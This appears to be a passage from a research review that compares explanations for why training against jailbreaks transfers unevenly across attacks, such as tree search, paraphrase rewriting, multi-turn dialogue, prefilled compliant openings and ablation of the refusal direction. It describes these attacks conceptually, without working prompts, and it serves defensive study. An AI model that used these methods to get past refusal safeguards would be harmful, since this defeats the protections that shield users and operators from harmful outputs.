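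| Explanation | Tree or graph search | Fixed template or adaptive rewriting | Single prompt or dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Even, because the prompts are alike | Better against the kind used in training | Better against the format used in training |
| Competing objectives | Even, if the prompts create the same conflicts | Depends on the conflicts, not on adaptation | Worse against dialogue, which adds a pull towards consistency |
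| Shallow refusal | Even, because both need a compliant opening | Worse against whichever makes that opening more natural | Worse against dialogue, unless the model can refuse late |
| Internal features | Even, if both use the same features | Uneven if the features differ | Uneven if the features differ |
| Search pressure | Worse against the more efficient search | Worse against adaptive rewriting, whatever the training | Even with equally effective budgets |

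For tree and graph searches, the Prompt Guard results fit the first four explanations, since training on TAP or GAP protected almost equally against both. The results don't test search pressure, because neither search could adapt to the filter. Running new TAP and GAP searches against the same trained model, with equal budgets, would distinguish search pressure from the other explanations.

Results from fixed templates and adaptive rewriting are more informative. The reversal between R2D2 and training on PAP prompts is consistent with explanations based on coverage or internal features, but not with search pressure alone. Coverage can also explain R2D2's protection against human-written templates if distance depends on whether an attack rewords the request, but researchers would need to choose that measure before seeing the results.

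The evidence on dialogue supports more than one explanation. Training on XGuard-Train's conversations protected far better against X-Teaming than against single prompts, which fits the coverage explanation. Training with TRACE used only single requests but also gave protection in conversations, which fits better with the idea that the strength of the refusal decision matters. STREAM's apparent failure against X-Teaming could be largely due to repeated attempts, which would fit the search pressure explanation.

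The coverage and internal-feature explanations are especially hard to tell apart, since a model may use different features for inputs that its training didn't cover. A researcher could look for two attacks whose prompts read very differently but affect the model's activations similarly, then train the model against one and test it on the other. Good transfer would support the internal-feature explanation, and poor transfer the coverage one.

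Competing objectives and shallow refusal also overlap. Under both explanations, an instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase should work, and both can explain why ShallowDefend's explicit decision helps. Supplying the opening directly is a cleaner test because the model has no instruction to obey and only has to continue the reply. Qi and colleagues' recovery training cut the success of that attack by more than 90%, so training can overcome the model's tendency to stay consistent with its opening, at least in a single reply. Running Crescendo against the same model would show whether this extends to a conversation.

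Shallow refusal and a single refusal direction may be two descriptions of the same thing. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that training on the first token of refusals explained the refusal direction that emerged in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Repetitive openings concentrated refusal in a few dimensions, while varied openings spread it out and made it harder to remove from the activations. Under both explanations, more varied refusals should therefore help. Labunets tested attacks that change activations directly, so the results don't show whether varied openings also protect against PAIR or TAP.

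Chance complicates all of these tests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models with the same training can have different weaknesses. The models still seem to refuse by a similar mechanism, since removing each model's own refusal direction roughly doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve. But a difference in how well one trained model resists TAP and Crescendo could be an accident of that training run. To attribute the difference to the training examples, a researcher would need to repeat the training several times and find the same difference.
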